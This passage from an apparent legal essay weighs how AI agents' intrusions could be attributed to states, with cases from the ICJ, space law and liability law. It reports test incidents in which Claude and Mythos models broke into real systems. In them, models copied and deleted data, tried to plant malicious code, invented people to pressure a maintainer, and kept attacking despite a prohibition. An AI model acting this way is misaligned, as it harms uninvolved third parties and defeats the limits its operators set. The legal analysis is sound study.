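All four prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts described the environment without ordering Claude to stay offline, and none said which systems were off limits. This would weaken a claim by a state in Anthropic's position that its agents had disobeyed, which would otherwise help it under Article 8. Anthropic now asks its partners to write such boundaries as instructions, for example by telling a model not to access the internet. The change is meant to make models safer, but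 it would also give an operator better evidence of what it had forbidden.

In three of the four incidents, effective control would fail for the usual reason that nobody chose the target. The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 is harder because the model was instructed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model recognised that the company it had found was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. It attacked the same company in all four runs of the exercise.

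It's as if an officer had ordered a raid on a village by name, without knowing that another village across the border had the same name. A claimant could argue that the soldiers followed their instructions, and that which village the officer meant doesn't matter for attribution. The operator would reply that it had ordered an attack only on a machine in a closed exercise. Four runs went the same way, which suggests that the instructions made the mistake easy to make and favours the claimant. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often, so a clearer task might have prevented the attack. Of all the 2026 incidents, this one has the strongest case for attribution based on specific instructions, so it's also the most likely to satisfy the tribunal's standard for a single person.

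The result under the complete dependence test would depend partly on how much independence the models had. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its surroundings as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A fighter who wants to abandon a mission but has no way to do so is close to being a mere instrument, so it would be awkward for a state to cite the Claude model's independence in its own defence.

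### The UK institute's test

The operator in this case, UK AISI, is part of a state. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its page for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Its staff ran the agents in its own research environment. The agents' acts would be attributable to the United Kingdom, even though nobody at the institute wanted them, unless a court required proof of control before attributing software's conduct to a state. Whether the United Kingdom breached any obligation to another state is a separate question, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

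The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the ten were runs of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which was run 43 times, so it did this in about one run in five. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

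If the control tests did apply, the institute would not have had effective control of that attempt. The institute gave the agent internet access so that it could download tools, and nobody picked the project or the maintainer. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The mistake would look like an instruction if the staff had known about it, but they hadn't. Some agents also behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

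The institute also did not adopt the agents' acts afterwards. The behaviour continued from 25 to 28 July because nobody was watching the tests live. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. Iran's leaders, by contrast, knew of the wrong at the embassy in Tehran and kept it going.

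Overall control is hard to establish for the same reason as in the other incidents: the test requires an organised group. The institute equipped the agents and set their challenge, but they worked in separate runs. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, but using those accounts didn't make them members of a group. They were even less organised than OpenAI's agents. Under the complete dependence test, a court would probably find that the institute exercised too little control. It controlled the agents' environment and task, but it hadn't made the models and had deliberately left the agents free to choose their own approach.

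Asking the agent to get approval might not have helped unless officials also asked the right questions. In simulated replays, Järviniemi and colleagues added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged this when asked directly, but it kept attacking, and it did so in every replay that included all 16 pieces of information. An official who received a request to "contact a simulated maintainer" might have signed it, and a court would then have to decide whether he had approved an attack on a real person. If he had separately asked whether the maintainer was real, he would probably have got a more accurate answer.

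The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This result may overstate how often a model would ignore an ordinary instruction, because they put the prohibition in the model's summary of its earlier work rather than in the original prompt, where operators would normally put it. Such a prohibition would not affect attribution for a state body such as the institute, but it could be the main defence for a ministry that used a private contractor. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes the safer view that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

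## Do control tests reward operators who look away?

Each kind of oversight added to the ministry's arrangement either made the hospital intrusion easier to attribute or made no difference. An operator that mainly wants to avoid responsibility might therefore decide to supervise its agent as little as possible.

### Two ministries

Suppose two ministries hire private contractors to run the same agent. The careful ministry requires its agent to ask before entering anyone else's machine, and an official answers every request. He approves a connection to a hospital's machine, thinking it belongs to the attackers. The careless ministry tells its contractor to defend the network and asks for no logs and no off switch. Its agent also enters a hospital's machine. Under the effective control test, the first intrusion is probably attributable to the state and the second is not, although the first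 ministry tried much harder to prevent it.

The careful ministry should have fewer intrusions to answer for. But supervision lowers a ministry's exposure only if it reduces the number of intrusions by a larger factor than it raises the chance of attribution. Suppose the careless ministry's agent enters ten outside systems a year and a court would attribute 10% of those intrusions to the state, while the careful ministry's agent enters two and a court would attribute 80% of them. Supervision then cuts intrusions by a factor of five but raises the chance of attribution by a factor of eight, so the careful ministry answers for an average of 1.6 intrusions a year and the careless one for 1.

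The overall control test would reduce this advantage, because a ministry that pays for an agent and helps plan its general activity could be responsible without approving anything. But a ministry could avoid responsibility under this test too by leaving the planning to the contractor.

The objection applies to only some kinds of oversight. Reading logs adds very little to the case for attribution, and a clear ban on entering outside systems helps the ministry's defence. But the tests do discourage approving individual acts and intervening in them, which is unfortunate because those are often the only ways to stop a particular intrusion.

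### Hidden control and missing control

The Yugoslavia tribunal had a related worry about governments that act through private people and then disown them. Such a government hides its control, so better evidence can expose it. The careless ministry is a harder case because it has no control of the operation for evidence to reveal.

Lawyers have raised the same problem in domestic law. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers whether agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others (their principals), could determine who pays for harm caused by AI agents. He quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that liability under that law depends on how much control the principal exercises, so operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

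Internet law once gave online services a similar reason to look away. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that carriers such as phone companies are traditionally not liable for what their customers say, while publishers such as newspapers are liable for what they choose to print. In the 1990s, American courts treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what users posted, but treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it did. Prodigy therefore faced greater liability for trying to keep its message boards clean. Congress removed that penalty in 1996 with a law that protects services whether or not they moderate.

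Congress solved the problem by reducing liability for everyone, which would do little to help the hospital. A German court took the opposite approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries, which it called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, Google would not reduce its liability by checking its summaries less.

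### What Serbia should have done

An operator can be responsible for its own carelessness even when its agent's acts are not attributed to it. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found that the killings were not attributable to Serbia but held it responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. Ignorance was a valid answer to the separate claim that Serbia had been complicit, but it did not excuse its failure to prevent the genocide.

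To be complicit, a state must have helped the killers while fully aware that they were committing genocide or about to. Serbia's aid had continued throughout, and the killers had used resources from that aid. But Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, which the Bosnian Serbs made shortly before carrying it out. The Court rejected the complicity claim by eleven votes to four.

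The duty to prevent genocide requires less knowledge, since it begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or "should normally have learned" of one. The state must then use all the means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which the Court judges by distance, political and other links, and what the state may lawfully do. The state doesn't have to succeed, but it can't defend inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

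Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention did. In 1993 the Court had ordered it to ensure that no forces under its influence committed genocide. There was also evidence that its president, Slobodan Milošević, had seen the danger. The American general Wesley Clark testified that when he asked Milošević how he could have allowed the killings, Milošević replied that he had warned General Mladić, who didn't listen. Milošević denied saying this. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it had the means to try and manifestly did not use them.

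The careless ministry would breach a similar duty. Not reading the logs would not excuse it if it should have known of the risk, and after the break-ins of 2026 any government that deploys an agent to trace hackers should know that the agent may enter other people's systems. The ministry might reply that it had no capacity to influence the agent because it had no switch, and if a court accepted that, the incentive to look away would return. But the Court counted financial links as well as the power to give orders, and the ministry pays the contractor. A switch that the contractor had offered and the ministry had declined was probably also a means reasonably available to the ministry.

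The hospital's government would still have to identify the duty. The International Court of Justice confined its ruling to the Genocide Convention and expressly did not decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent wrongs by others. Iran's duty to protect the American embassy came from specific rules about diplomats. Even where a duty exists, its content may be unclear. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec, 2026) sums up a series of articles on whether the law of state responsibility is in crisis, several of which dealt with vaguely worded obligations.

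### Breach without compensation

The remedy is a further weakness. The Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide but awarded Bosnia no money. Compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury, and the Court could not say that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had fulfilled its duty. It therefore declared the breach and treated that declaration as enough. Al-Khasawneh agreed with the majority about the breach but voted against its ruling on remedies.

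Causation therefore decided whether Serbia had to pay compensation, but not whether it had breached its duty. Suppose the careless ministry had to compensate the victims of a quarter of the nine intrusions a year that are not attributable to it. It would pay for 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 intrusions a year, about twice as many as the careful ministry, assuming the careful one had met its duty. Compensating the victims of just 7% of the nine would make carelessness the more expensive policy. If victims received only declarations, carelessness would remain cheaper, although a declaration may embarrass a government.

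Causation may be easier to prove for software than it was for Srebrenica, because an investigator can replay an agent's run with a supervisor added, as Canale and Soulis did with their online shop. Nobody could test whether a firmer warning from Belgrade would have prevented the massacre in July 1995. If a supervisor kept the agent out of the hospital in 95 of 100 replays, the claimant would have good evidence that supervision would have prevented the intrusion. But the claimant would need a record of the original run, and a careless ministry may not have required the contractor to keep one. A court could then draw an inference against the ministry from the missing record, much as Al-Khasawneh wanted the Court to do with Serbia's unedited defence documents.

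### The incentive to contract out

If officials run the agent themselves, the intrusion is the ministry's act under the tool view, however little they supervised the agent. Pacholska's proposal to treat fully autonomous weapons much like state organs would have the same effect. On either view, a ministry that runs its own agent can't reduce its legal exposure by supervising it less.

A ministry can reduce its legal exposure by hiring a private contractor to run the agent. The control tests then apply to the ministry's dealings with the contractor, so a ministry that wanted to avoid responsibility would hire a company on a broad contract and ask few questions. Due diligence and rules that don't depend on control are most needed in this situation.

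### Rules that do not depend on control

Four kinds of rule could make someone responsible for an agent's act without proof of control.

| Rule | What the claimant would have to prove | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm, and the defendant is the person the rule makes liable | The defendant pays even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented |
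| Attribution to the user | The defendant used the system for the purpose in question | The existing model law covers only contracts |
| Registration | Which registered agent acted | It misses unregistered agents and doesn't decide who must pay |
| A treaty like those on space objects | The state has the connection with the agent that the treaty specifies | Governments would answer for private operators, and would first have to agree to do so |

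Under strict liability, each ministry would be liable for every intrusion its agent made, so the careful ministry in the example would be liable for two a year and the careless one for ten. Supervision would then be worth paying for whenever it cost less than the harm it prevented. But this incentive fails if the operator cannot pay for the damage. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the company's expected payment is at most $5,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help, provided insurers charged careless operators more.

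The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, written by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) for countries to enact, bases attribution on use. The parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If a hospital's automated purchasing agent ordered 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, the order would be attributed to the hospital even if nobody there had expected it. The hospital could still rely on other rules about the consequences of such an order, such as a rule on mistakes.

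Under this rule, an operator cannot change the result by watching more or less closely. The law covers systems that can act without "necessary" human review, and according to the guide UNCITRAL published with it, that word keeps a system within the law even if a person oversees it. But the rule applies only between parties to a contract, and the hospital has no contract with the ministry. If a legislature extended the rule to intrusions, it would also have to say who "uses" an agent when a ministry pays for it and a contractor runs it, because each would say the other was the user.

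Any of these rules fails if nobody can tell whose agent acted. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal registry that ties every agent to at least one identified person or company and records the agent's authority in machine-readable terms. It also suggests that organisations deal only with registered agents. An operator could then hardly deny a connection with an agent registered in its name. But it could still register the agent to a subsidiary with no money, so the scheme would also need to require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Registration would work better for agents that place orders or sign contracts than for those that break into servers, because a server's owner has no chance to check the register before a break-in.

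### Agents as space objects

A treaty could go further and make states answer for private operators, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does for space. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise private activities. *Space Liability* (Hobe) explains that Article VII and the later Liability Convention make the launching state liable for damage. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. *Autonomous Weapons War Crimes and Accountability* (Lee, 2024) uses the Outer Space Treaty to address the lack of accountability for autonomous weapons.

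By analogy, a treaty on AI agents could make a state liable if it runs an agent, procures one, or hosts the computers on which one runs. The careless ministry would be liable because it procured the agent, even though it had asked no questions. The Liability Convention also distinguishes between victims. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liable for damage to another state's object in space only if there was fault. Similarly, an agent treaty could impose absolute liability for damage to a hospital but require fault when two defensive agents damage each other's networks.

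Space law also requires a state to supervise, whereas under the control tests supervision can make a state responsible. Under Article VIII, a state retains jurisdiction and control over an object on its register, which some lawyers read as a duty to keep control. A state that supervised less would therefore risk breaching the treaty without escaping liability.

The analogy is weaker in practice. Launches are rare and easy to see, while a company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy an open-weight model. A state that had to answer for all of them would need to watch private computing closely, which many people would not want. States that host large data centres would also have a strong reason not to sign.

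### The proposals of late 2026

The debate in the United States has mainly been about private lawsuits. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, that experts doubted whether American law covered rogue agents, and that Congress was drafting bills. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if the law gives companies a reason to be careful. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports liability but argues that the law needs three changes before AI companies would answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

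Others want strict liability. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), first published by The Conversation, argues that it would shift risk from society to the companies that seek vast revenues from AI. The main alternative is negligence, which makes people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* objects that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents, some victims of a careful operator will receive nothing.

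On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, partly over the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. Because a lack of supervision is part of the alleged wrong, OpenAI could hardly use it as a defence.

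Kolt would also base liability on carelessness. He cites an American restatement of agency law under which a principal is liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. A comparable rule could reach the developer that trained a model as well as the company that deployed it. He would divide liability by who could have prevented or repaired the harm, considering what each company knew (from safety tests, for example) and whether it could change the agent's design or operation. This is more sensible than asking only who had control, but it could still reward looking away, to a lesser degree, if a company could reduce its share of liability by running fewer safety tests. A court would do better to ask what the company could readily have found out.

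Kolt finds another perverse incentive in the standard of care. Agency law expects more of agents with special skills, so a rule modelled on it might hold a medical AI agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies, whose versions would be less safe.

### Operators who could not have foreseen the act

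The main objection to strict liability is that it seems unfair to operators who could not have foreseen what their agents would do. A small clinic that rents an agent to book appointments didn't train the model and can't test it thoroughly. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that if operators have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, the size of that risk will discourage them from using agents at all. Some reduction in use would be desirable, because an operator that has to pay for unavoidable harm has a reason to use risky agents less. But the clinic might also give up an agent whose benefits far exceed its risks, because one very large claim could ruin the clinic.

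Far fewer acts are unforeseeable than operators may think. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that foreseeability generally concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. The ministry needed to foresee only that an agent built to trace attackers might enter a stranger's system, not that it would enter this hospital's system on this night. Operators ought to know about that kind of harm, because there are public reports of agents exceeding their instructions. Employees' unapproved use of agents doesn't help a company's directors either, because the directors should have informed themselves.

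Marques makes a similar argument about outsiders who manipulate a state's AI. Security specialists know well that attackers can corrupt a system's training data or feed it misleading input, so a state that failed to guard against these techniques could not easily call the result unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

Some acts will still surprise everyone. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents, because their behaviour is highly unpredictable and there is still little visibility into it or accountability for it. Such a requirement would also leave victims to bear the cost of the most surprising acts. The hospital could foresee the intrusion no better than the ministry could, and the hospital had not chosen to use the agent. That is a good reason to make the operator's side pay, but a weaker reason to make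 the clinic pay everything when the developer knows far more about the model and sells it to thousands of others. A law could let victims claim from either the clinic or the developer, require both to insure, and let them divide the cost by contract.
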